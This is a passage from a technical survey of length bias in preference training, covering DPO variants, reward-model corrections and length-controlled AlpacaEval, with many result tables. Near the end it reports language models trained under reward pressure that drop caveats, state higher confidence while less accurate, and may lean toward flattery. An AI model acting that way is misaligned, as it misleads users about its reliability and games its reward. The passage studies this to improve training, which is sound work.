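Only R-DPO and BA-DPO give much more weight to a pair when the shorter response won. The other methods reduce or remove the effect of the token count and otherwise use the labels unchanged.

### Does normalization help?

The best-known result in favor of length normalization comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which compared several objectives while developing its Tülu 3 models. All runs started from an early version of the model and used UltraFeedback. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷ except in the row marked "lower rate", where it was 1 × 10⁻⁷:

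| Objective | β | Passes through the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 55.7 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| SimPO | 2 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO, lower rate | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
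| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Two PPO runs scored 54.5 and 55.5, both below the starting model, so length-normalized DPO was the only objective that improved on it. The team then used length-normalized DPO to train the final models, with β set to 5 and one pass over the training data.

The comparison was uneven, though, because plain DPO had one run and the normalized version had six. None of the normalized runs that used plain DPO's learning rate and three passes beat the starting model. Scores rose with a higher β, a lower learning rate or fewer passes, all of which limit drift from the starting model. Plain DPO might also have scored higher with a single pass.

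Length normalization is still in use. *Limite 1B*, a November 2026 report on a small math model, describes 140 updates of length-normalized DPO with 128 pairs each, a β of 5 and no truncated sequences. The delta-learning pairs come from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B and can have a large length gap, so normalization is a natural choice. The finished model scores 94% on AIME 2026, but it went through three rounds of reinforcement learning after DPO, so that score is weak evidence about the choice of loss.

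A result from May 2026 points the other way. Huang and colleagues added length normalization to their attention-weighted version of DPO and trained Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard | 52.1% | 44.6% |
| AlpacaEval, plain win rate | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 60.8% | 62.0% |

Huang and colleagues raised β from 0.005 to 2.0 for the length-normalized loss. The responses averaged about 360 tokens, and 0.005 × 360 is 1.8, which is close to the β they used, so a badly scaled β probably wasn't the problem. They suspect that the normalized loss maximizes the average reward per token, when the goal is to maximize the total reward of the answer.

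Answer length may also explain these results. The plain AlpacaEval win rate fell while the length-controlled one rose, as we would expect if answers became shorter and the judge preferred long ones. The same preference could have lowered the scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Normalization also had little to correct, because chosen responses in this dataset averaged 357 tokens and rejected ones 366. It might have a larger effect on data with a larger length gap.

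The results for SimPO vary even more. In tests by Huang and colleagues, SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct to 56.8%, against 49.0% for DPO, but lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.73 to 6.51. Lu and colleagues found that Tülu 2 scored 30% on grade-school math with SimPO, against 43% with DPO. On the dialogue data, the SimPO model's answers shrank to an average of 15 tokens. In one case, where the preferred response offered to send some links, it wrote only "Sure!". GPT-4 still preferred its answers over those of the starting model 79% of the time. These researchers kept most settings the same for every method, which may have put SimPO at a disadvantage, but SimPO also lacks a reference model, which would help limit the damage from a poor setting.

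### A comparison on human labels

The newest comparison, *BA-DPO* (September 2026), covers both ways of correcting for length. The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on MultiPref, which has 30,847 human judgments after ties are removed. Every method used a β of 0.1, and all methods at a given model size used the same reference model. The researchers trained each version three times and measured the average length of its answers to 300 new prompts.

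They also measured how much each model relied on length. They calculated its accuracy on held-out pairs, meaning how often the response with the higher implicit reward was the one the annotator had preferred. The "gap" in the table is the accuracy on pairs whose responses differ greatly in length minus the accuracy on pairs whose responses are similar in length. A positive gap suggests that the model has learned the annotators' preference for length.

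| | 0.5B: tokens | Gap | Judge score | 8B: tokens | Gap | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 289 | – | −1.34 | 310 | – | 4.85 |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | −0.66 | 378 | 0.095 | 6.52 |
| BA-DPO, shared θ | 341 | 0.019 | −0.66 | 344 | 0.034 | 6.10 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.040 | −0.74 | 317 | −0.038 | 5.73 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | −0.76 | 383 | 0.061 | 6.70 |

DPO added 96 tokens in one case and 68 in the other. R-DPO removed 77% and 89% of these increases, and BA-DPO removed 45% and 50%. SamPO's answers were 36 tokens longer than DPO's at 0.5 billion parameters, but at 8 billion the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The actual differences may be larger, because the researchers capped answers at 512 tokens, which would have shortened the longest ones.

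SamPO's result makes sense if most of the length bias on MultiPref is in the labels. The longer response won 73% of the judgments in which the lengths differed a lot, and equalizing the number of tokens doesn't change which response won. SamPO also drifted further from the reference model than DPO did, which can lengthen answers by itself.

R-DPO appears to have overcorrected. Its gap is negative at both sizes, which *BA-DPO* interprets as the model now favoring the shorter response. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. With 3,035 judgments in the held-out set, the gap has a standard error of nearly 0.02, and the repeated training runs don't reduce that error because they all used the same judgments. The preference for shorter responses is beyond doubt at an α of 0.02, though. That model agreed with the annotators on only 28.7% of the pairs with a large length difference,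 and always picking the shorter response would score about 27%.

The researchers did not try any α below 0.005 on the smaller model. Since 0.005 removed too much and 0 removes nothing, a value in between might have closed the gap as well as BA-DPO did. BA-DPO's main advantage may be that it finds a reasonable strength without a search.

A gap of zero can also mean that a model has learned very little. In a closely related set of runs, the smaller DPO model agreed with 64.0% of the labels on pairs with a large length difference but only 52.1% on pairs of similar length, where guessing would get 50%. BA-DPO removed the reliance on length, but its agreement was barely better than chance on both kinds of pairs, at 52.6% and 51.6%.

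The judge is a reward model, and its scores don't establish which method gives the best answers. At 8 billion parameters, the scores rise with length across every method in the table, from the reference model at 310 tokens to SamPO at 383. BA-DPO scores 6.10 against 6.52 for DPO, which could mean that its answers are worse or only that they are shorter. At 0.5 billion, the scores don't follow length, and BA-DPO ties with DPO while using 43 fewer tokens.

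Correcting for length can also shift the model towards another surface feature. At an α of 0.02, 70% of R-DPO's answers used Markdown formatting, compared with 62% of DPO's, even though R-DPO's answers were much shorter. The researchers then declared formatting as the attribute in BA-DPO and closed the corresponding gap for the smaller model. BA-DPO corrects only for features that the developer names in advance.

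### When DPO runs in rounds

Developers often repeat DPO, so a small push towards length can accumulate. Lu and colleagues tested a simple form of this, in which the pairs stay the same and the reference model is replaced by a newer version of the trained model. These are the average answer lengths in tokens:

| Model and data | DPO | Repeated DPO | SamPO | Repeated SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 13B, UltraFeedback | 372 | 400 | 339 | 347 |
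| Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 422 | 403 | 375 | 377 |
| Pythia 2.8B, dialogue | 250 | 254 | 113 | 138 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 54 | 67 | 70 | 50 |

Repeating DPO lengthened its answers in three of four cases, by at most a quarter, so runaway growth isn't inevitable. SamPO's answers also grew in three cases, but they were shorter than repeated DPO's in all four.

The risk is greater when the model writes new responses in every round. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model writes answers with the features that won before, the labeling favors those features again, and the next round strengthens them. In this setup, the previous round's implicit reward also decides which of two new answers is better. That reward tends to rise with length on a model's own answers, so longer answers could win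 even if nobody had preferred them. Labeling new pairs by the average log-ratio would avoid this, whatever loss the training uses.

Kim and colleagues controlled the instructions given to the model and kept the loss unchanged. They first used GPT-4o to infer which features had decided each of 10,000 human-style preference labels, choosing from a fixed list that included conciseness, clarity and tone. A classifier then assigned features to new prompts, adjusted so that each feature stayed as common as in the original data. Another model turned these features into instructions, which the model being trained was given when it wrote its answers. If conciseness decided a tenth of the original preferences, about a tenth of the prompts in every round would include an instruction to be concise.

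Kim and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and ran four rounds with 5,000 new prompts each. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 7.66 points over the fine-tuned starting model, which was 2.11 points more than the gain from repeated DPO with an external reward model. They report that length bias also decreased, although they hadn't designed the method for that. The method is more complicated than adding a term to the loss, but it addresses length along with the other features on the list.

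### Choosing a method and its strength

The choice of objective should depend on the audit of the data. If the two responses in most pairs have similar lengths and the longer one wins no more often than the shorter one, plain DPO is a reasonable start. If the labels clearly favor longer responses and a filter like the one for Olmo 3 would discard too many pairs, R-DPO and BA-DPO are reasonable candidates, because they correct for that bias in the labels. If longer responses win no more often but the lengths within pairs vary widely, length-normalized DPO, SamPO or LD-DPO makes more sense. SimPO is mainly worth considering when there isn't enough memory for a reference model and there is time to tune it.

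For R-DPO, a developer can estimate a starting value of α by fitting a logistic regression that predicts which response won from the difference in token length. Suppose responses that are 200 tokens longer win 73% of the time. The log-odds are log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, which is 0.005 per token. This estimate treats every win of a longer response as bias, so it's an upper limit. On MultiPref, the θ that BA-DPO learned was 20 to 30% below the corresponding estimate from the labels. A sensible search would therefore start at half the estimate, here 0.0025, and try a few values on either side.

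The developer then raises α until the accuracy gap on held-out pairs is close to zero, meaning that the model agrees with the labels about equally often on pairs with large and small length differences. A clearly negative gap means that α is too high. With a few hundred held-out pairs, the gap is too noisy to be useful, and even 3,000 judgments leave an error of about 0.02 either way.

The per-token penalty doesn't have to apply to every domain. A proof may need to be long, and the Olmo 3 team applied its length filter only to chat. A developer could likewise set α to zero for math and code, or estimate it separately for each domain.

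For length-normalized DPO, a cautious starting β is the value that works for plain DPO times the average response length, which gives 0.1 × 250 = 25 for UltraFeedback. The Tülu 3 team got its best results with 5, but trained for a single pass through the data. Trying 5, 10 and 25 for one pass each would cover most of the useful range. For LD-DPO, 0.5 is a good first value of α. Lower values further reduce the weight on the longer response's EOS, so the developer should watch how often answers reach the output limit.

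Whichever method the developer chooses, the comparison with plain DPO should include a few values of β for each and compare runs that have moved equally far from the reference model. Otherwise a method can appear to control length only because it changed the model less.

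## Length bias in reward models and how to correct it

Developers use reward models to label new preference pairs, to pick the best of several samples and to train language models with reinforcement learning. If the reward model favors long responses, the new labels, the chosen samples and the trained language models will too. Developers can correct this bias while they train the reward model, by adjusting its scores afterwards, or by editing its internal computations. Checking whether a correction has worked is harder, because the most common measure of length bias can be zero even when the reward model scores responses of one length much higher than those of another.

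### Measuring the bias

For the pooled correlation, a developer scores responses to many prompts and computes the correlation between score and length across all of them. For the within-prompt correlation, the developer scores several responses to each prompt, computes the correlation for each prompt separately and averages the results. These invented scores show how the two can differ:

| Prompt | Lengths (tokens) | Scores |
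|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 100, 200, 300 | 1.1, 1.4, 1.7 |
| Hard question | 300, 400, 500 | 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 |

For both prompts, each extra 100 tokens raises the score by 0.3, so the within-prompt correlation between length and score is 1. The pooled correlation is 0 because answers to the hard question are longer but score lower on average, which cancels out the preference for length within each prompt.

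The within-prompt correlation is more useful than the pooled correlation because labeling pairs, picking the best sample and reinforcement learning all depend on how responses to the same prompt compare. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt doesn't affect the Bradley-Terry loss, but it can change the pooled correlation. For example, adding 0.4 to the three scores for the hard question would raise the pooled correlation from 0 to 0.63 without changing how the responses to that question compare.

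To separate length bias from quality, which neither correlation can do, a developer can add words that contribute nothing to an answer and check how its score changes. For the grade-school math test in *One Bias After Another*, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, averaging 171 and 184 words. It then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is the original or the expanded version.

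All five reward models in the test showed a length bias, but in different directions. An older model built on DeBERTa did no better than chance with the original answers, but usually picked the correct answer when it was made longer. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, which seems to have made the models prefer shorter answers.

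One of these newer models, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, is biased against wordy answers but still tended to give longer responses higher scores on the benchmark RewardBench 2, with a pooled correlation of 0.267. A positive correlation therefore doesn't prove that a reward model favors padding. A developer who relied on the correlation might add a length penalty and make this model's bias against wordiness worse.

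### Correcting the bias during training

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length. The sum of the two scores has to predict the labels through the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss pushes the length score to follow the number of tokens and the quality score to ignore it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r_Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(r_L, |y|)$$

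Here ρ is a correlation, *r_Q* the quality score and *r_L* the length score. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score correlates perfectly with length and the quality score is uncorrelated with length. The length score absorbs the annotators' preference for length, much as θ does in BA-DPO. After training, the developer discards it and uses only the quality score.

*ODIN*'s loss computes both correlations over a training batch that mixes many prompts. The quality score could therefore reach zero correlation with length in the same way as the scores in the example, while still favoring longer answers within each prompt.

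To test the method, Chen and colleagues trained many language models with different settings and compared the best result at each answer length. At equal length, models trained on the quality score did better than models trained on an ordinary reward model. This held for PPO and for a simpler algorithm called ReMax, even when the runs with the ordinary reward model included length penalties and limits on the maximum reward. A length penalty during reinforcement learning also helped, but less than the quality score did.

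*Reward Bias Substitution* summarizes later attempts to reproduce this, which had mixed results. Bu and colleagues found in 2025 that a judge preferred the *ODIN* model's answers 28% of the time and the uncorrected model's 31%. The *ODIN* answers were 21% shorter (206 tokens against 261), so this could count as a success if brevity matters. Kim and colleagues reported a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% with *ODIN* and 19.0% without the correction. But their *ODIN* model also did worse than the model it had started from, so that run may have failed.

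Discarding the length score also discards any real benefit of length. Bu and colleagues found that *ODIN* and length-balanced training data each more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted a longer answer. Their method keeps the length score and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. After PPO, the judge preferred this method's answers to the uncorrected model's by 37% to 28%, and they were shorter, at 228 tokens.

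Balancing the data can also reduce the reward model's accuracy. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths in their WebGPT pairs, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On RLCD, accuracy fell by 6.9 points, while the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

Another approach is to train the reward model on comparisons with a length instruction in the prompt, as in *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, which builds on LIFT. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, PPO gave better results with that reward model than with an ordinary one. The method doesn't assume that long and short answers are equally good, but it requires retraining the reward model.

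### Adjusting the scores afterwards

The simplest way to correct a trained reward model for length bias is to subtract a fixed penalty per character, commonly 0.001 points, from each response's score. A response that is 1,000 characters longer than another then loses one more point. That difference may decide most comparisons if the model's scores lie close together, but hardly any if they are spread over 40 points.

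Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead estimate from the scores themselves how much a reward model favors each length. Their method, locally weighted regression, works as follows:

1. Collect the scores and lengths of a large set of responses.
2. To find the typical score at, say, 1,200 characters, select a fixed fraction of the responses, those closest to that length.
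3. Fit a straight line to their scores, giving more weight to the closest lengths, and read off its value at 1,200.
4. Do the same for every other length, then repeat the fit a few times with less weight on responses whose scores are far from the curve.
5. Subtract the typical score for its length from each response's score.

If r̂ is the typical score at a given length, the corrected margin between two responses is

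$$m_{\text{corrected}} = \big[r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big] - \big[\hat r(|y_1|) - \hat r(|y_2|)\big]$$

Suppose a 1,200-character response scores 2.1 and a 700-character response scores 1.8, while the typical scores at those lengths are 1.9 and 1.4. The longer response leads by 0.3, but the typical gap between those lengths is 0.5. Subtracting the typical gap gives a corrected margin of −0.2, so the shorter response ranks higher.

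The method assumes that longer responses are no better than shorter ones on average. Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that this is often false. When it is false, the regression also removes some of the reward for quality.

Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench. The average absolute correlation between score and length was 0.293 before correction, 0.209 with the fixed penalty and 0.023 with regression. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that accuracy rose by an average of 3.11 points with regression and the penalty together, and by 2.93 with regression alone. Five models got worse with regression, by about a point at most. The correction takes 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 responses.

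They then used the corrected scores to label pairs for DPO. Compared with using uncorrected scores, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B. It also recovered some of the accuracy that the models had lost to DPO on eight other benchmarks.

A later test found smaller gains and clear signs of overcorrection. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, applied the penalty and the regression to two reward models, FsfairX and a 2-billion-parameter model called GRM. In RM-Bench, the response with the more elaborate style is the better one on the Easy part and the worse one on the Hard part. The last column of the table shows how often the reward model chose the longer response when labeling new pairs. The neuron edit is their own method.

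| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | RM-Bench overall | Chosen is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% | 63.2% |
| | Penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% | 41.1% |
| | Regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% | 41.7% |
| | Neuron edit | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% | 63.4% |
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| | Penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 25.7% |
| | Regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.7% |
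| | Neuron edit | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 51.7% |

A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on Easy and Hard pairs. Regression almost achieved this for GRM, but it reversed the bias of FsfairX, which then did 20 points better when the plainer response was correct. FsfairX's overall score stayed at 71.3%, so a developer who looked only at that number would have missed the reversal.

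The fixed penalty had its strongest effect on GRM's labels, where the chosen response was longer in only a quarter of pairs. When Shinoda and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on those labels, its answers averaged 1,400 characters, down from 1,507 before DPO. With regression-corrected FsfairX labels, Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate was 5.3 points higher than with uncorrected labels, but its plain win rate was 2.7 points lower.

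### Editing the reward model itself

The neuron edit is based on the idea that a small part of the network may carry the information about length. Shinoda and colleagues ran 500 RewardBench examples through each reward model and measured how strongly each neuron's activation at the last token correlated with response length. They repeated this for the number of paragraphs, bold passages and exclamation marks, and for the share of words copied from the prompt. They then fixed the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations at their median values, so they no longer respond to the text. This affected 1.7% of GRM's neurons and 0.085% of FsfairX's.

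In one example, FsfairX scored a long answer that attributed autumn colors to an invented "autumn hormone" at −3.031, just above a short, correct answer at −3.047. After the edit, the long answer scored −3.125 and the short one scored −3.063, so the correct answer ranked higher.

Shinoda and colleagues stress that their method avoids the losses on Easy pairs that the penalty and regression cause, but for FsfairX this is mostly because the edit changed so little. On RewardBench pairs where the shorter response was better, the edit raised accuracy only from 77.93% to 78.02%, while regression raised it to 85.95%.

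The results for GRM are more encouraging. Replacing the original labels with labels from the edited model raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9% and its plain win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%. Labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model gave a length-controlled rate of 40.6% and a plain rate of 49.6%. The edited model's labels did not lead to shorter answers than the original labels did, so the edit must have improved something other than length.

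*One Bias After Another* describes a simpler edit. The state from which a reward model computes its score is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a vector **h**. The researchers averaged this vector over wordy correct answers and over concise ones, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction **p** that represents wordiness. They then removed that direction from the state of every response:

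$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

After the edit, the score no longer depends on **p**, whether the reward model previously favored or penalized wordy answers. A fixed penalty can't correct both biases because it always favors shorter answers. In the math test, the edit narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers for models with either bias. On RewardBench 2, it reduced the DeBERTa model's correlation between score and length from 0.611 to 0.067, and the average accuracy of the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

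If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in **h**, as in most reward models, removing **p** from the weights once has the same effect as removing it from every response. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit the weights this way but choose the direction differently. They train a small additional network to recognize length, confidence, flattery and other features, using natural differences between responses and deliberate rewrites. For each feature, they find the direction in which the reward model's state changes as that feature changes. They then make the strongest edit that lowers accuracy on held-out pairs by no more than a set amount.

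For a new dataset, the method ranks the features by how strongly the scores depend on them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It needs responses for this but no labels. Here are the average accuracies of five reward models:

| Test | Original | With up to four edits |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard part | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% |

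These gains are larger than those of two methods that retrain the reward model. But in at least the first two tests, the wrong answer in each pair has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that penalized elaborate style would also do well. Regression raised FsfairX's score on the Hard part by 30 points while reversing its bias, so a higher score there doesn't show that a correction is the right size.

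The training results are better evidence. Liu and colleagues trained two language models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Qwen3 4B's answers grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model and averaged 285 words with the edited one. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated their quality at 4.29 out of 10 with the original reward model and 4.53 with the edited one, and found less padding and flattery with the edited one. For Llama 3.2 3B, the edit shortened answers from 318 to 291 words at nearly the same quality (4.02 and 4.01).

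### When the pooled correlation is misleading

The pooled correlation can fall to zero because a correction has replaced one bias with another. Suppose a reward model gives these scores, and a developer subtracts the straight line that best fits all six:

| Prompt | Lengths (tokens) | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 100, 200, 300 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.1, −0.2, −0.5 |
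| Essay request | 300, 400, 500 | 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 | 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 |

Before the correction, 100 extra tokens raise the reward by only 0.1 within a prompt. The line fitted to the pooled data rises by 0.4 per 100 tokens, mainly because the essays are longer and also score higher. Subtracting this line reduces the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.85 to 0, but within a prompt, 100 extra tokens now lower the reward by 0.3, a bias toward brevity three times as strong as the original bias toward length.

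*Reward Bias Substitution*, published in May 2026, found this pattern in practice. The researchers had Llama 3.2 1B Instruct write 64 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Five reward models each picked the best answer, with and without a correction. On AlpacaEval, regression cut the average absolute pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. The within-prompt correlations on the same prompts were as follows:

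| Reward model | No correction | Regression | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 |

After regression, all four newer models preferred shorter answers. Three of them had preferred longer answers before, and in two of those, the Qwen models, the new preference was stronger than the old one. The correlation with length also grew stronger in the fourth model, which had not preferred longer answers before. On GSM8K, regression left all five models preferring longer answers, and in the four newer ones this preference was stronger than any length preference they had before. Whether the correction favors long or short answers therefore depends on the prompts.

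Picking the best of many samples magnifies the effect of even a weak correlation between score and length. If scores and lengths follow a joint normal distribution, the best of 64 answers scores about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. Its expected length, in standard deviations from the average, is that number times the within-prompt correlation. For the smallest Skywork model, the selected answer would be about 0.2 standard deviations longer than average without the correction and 0.5 shorter with it. If the standard deviation of length is 100 tokens, that is 21 tokens longer or 53 shorter. With only two samples, the corrected model's answer would be 13 tokens shorter than average.

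The effect on quality was small. The researchers used length-controlled win rate, where 50% means no difference, to compare the answers selected with and without regression. The win rate was significantly below 50% for the Allen Institute model (48.7%) and Skywork's Qwen 8B (48.2%), and significantly above it for DeBERTa (50.4%) and Skywork's Qwen 0.6B (51.2%). On GSM8K, the largest change was for the Allen Institute model, whose accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

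The within-prompt correlation doesn't predict these results well either. The smallest Skywork model had by far the strongest preference for short answers after regression, yet it had the best win rate of the five. Removing the wordiness direction brought the Allen Institute model's correlation close to zero, but its win rate was only 46.2%, lower than with regression. For the other four models, removing the direction gave win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%.

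Three of the researchers had also helped develop the direction method, so the comparison isn't independent. The researchers used the regression at its default strength, though they acknowledge that Huang and colleagues had made the strength adjustable for datasets where length and quality are related. A weaker correction might have avoided some of the reversals.

A developer can also avoid the problem by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the regression. In the example above, the fitted line would then rise by 0.1 per 100 tokens, and subtracting that line would remove the preference for length within both prompts. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they corrected GPT-4's comparisons of two answers by predicting the margin from the difference in length. That version is better suited to how reward models are used than a regression on pooled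 scores.

### Does the pressure move to other features?

A language model that can no longer earn reward through length may find another feature that the reward model likes. *Reward Bias Substitution* tests this with GRPO on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, using Skywork's Llama 8B reward model and a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The results are averages over four runs each:

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
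|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the strongest penalty, the model was wrong more often but stated higher confidence in its answers. Training without a penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty must have caused both changes. The researchers argue that expressing doubt takes words and reward models tend to prefer confident answers, so a model penalized for length drops its caveats.

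The fall in accuracy is well supported, but its size is uncertain. Accuracy under the strongest penalty has a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52%. The explanation for the fall is less certain. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and dropping caveats doesn't by itself make an answer wrong. The researchers also didn't measure whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. The penalty was severe, since a margin of 8 points corresponds to a 99.97% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. The milder penalty shortened answers by 16 tokens, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance.

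A penalty on length could also increase flattery, because flattering answers can be shorter. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the GRPO runs, however, the models didn't become significantly more likely to abandon an answer when a user questioned it.

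*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that no score computed on a fixed dataset can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response in the dataset is known. The responses a language model learns to write depend on the model it started from as well as on the reward, and the dataset may not contain them. The proof constructs four starting models for which the same correction gives identical benchmark results but different outcomes after training.

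The researchers reviewed 30 published methods and found none with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. The methods may still work. Twelve of them improved the language model's results, but their developers hadn't measured enough other features. The standard is also hard to meet because it requires a reliable measure of true quality, and it covers only the features that someone has thought to measure.

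### Checking a correction

The developer should start with the filler test and the within-prompt correlation on prompts like those the reward model will score. If padding doesn't raise the score, a length penalty isn't justified, even if the pooled correlation is positive. If padding does raise it, a regression on scores and lengths centered within each prompt takes little effort to try first. A developer with access to the model's internal state can instead remove a wordiness direction.

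To choose how strongly to correct for length, a developer can test the reward model on two equally large sets of reliably labeled pairs, one in which the longer response is better and one in which the shorter response is better. A stronger correction will usually lower accuracy on the first set and raise it on the second. The developer can reasonably stop strengthening it before the loss on the first set exceeds the gain on the second. Rewards may still correlate with length at that point if longer answers really are better.

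The last check is to pick the best of 64 samples or run a short training job, with and without the correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends running this check with at least two different starting models and measuring confidence and flattery along with length. Accuracy on open questions is also worth measuring, since it fell in the GRPO runs while multiple-choice scores stayed the same.

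## Evaluating models without rewarding length

Developers usually test whether training has improved a model's answers by measuring its win rate against a baseline. Both models answer the same prompts, a judge model compares each pair of answers, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. If the judge favors longer answers, training that lengthens answers will raise the win rate even if the answers are no better. In the *BA-DPO* experiments, for example, the judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models rose in exact order of answer length.

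Answer length can greatly affect win rates on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model from November 2023 both writes the baseline answers and acts as the judge. In March 2024, a Mistral model trained with DPO had a win rate of 34.9% with answers averaging 2,616 characters, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had 15.8% with answers averaging 1,140. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimated what the win rates would have been if every answer had been as long as the baseline's. The estimates were almost equal, at 30.0% for the Mistral model and 30.2% for GPT-4.

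### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

The method first predicts the judge's choices from three things, one of which is length, and then repeats the prediction with the length difference set to zero. For each prompt *x*, the judge gives a probability that the answer from model *m* is better than the answer from the baseline *b*. A logistic regression predicts that probability:

$$P(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\frac{|y_m| - |y_b|}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

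The model term is the difference in overall strength. In the length term, *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how much length affects this model's results. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the first few hundred extra characters change the length term much more than the next few hundred. In the instruction term, γ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and ψ measures how strongly a model's results depend on that difficulty.

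Dubois and colleagues first estimated γ for every prompt from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then fitted the other numbers for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they dropped the length term and averaged the predictions over all prompts:

$$\text{win rate}_{\text{LC}} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

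Without the instruction and length terms, a model with a strength difference of −0.5 has a 38% chance of winning. If its φ is 0.8 and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. This brings the total to 0.11 and the chance of winning to 53%. An answer four standard deviations longer than the baseline's would have only a slightly higher chance, 57%.

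The result still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline would turn a score of 38% into 62%.

The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing prompts. If a model wins more often where its answers are longest relative to the baseline's, φ goes up. This can go wrong if the model writes most on the subjects it knows best, because some of the wins that come from its knowledge will be attributed to length. The length difference also has to vary from prompt to prompt. If a model's answers were always about 500 characters longer than the baseline's, the length term would be nearly the same for every prompt, and the regression couldn't separate the effect of length from that of quality.

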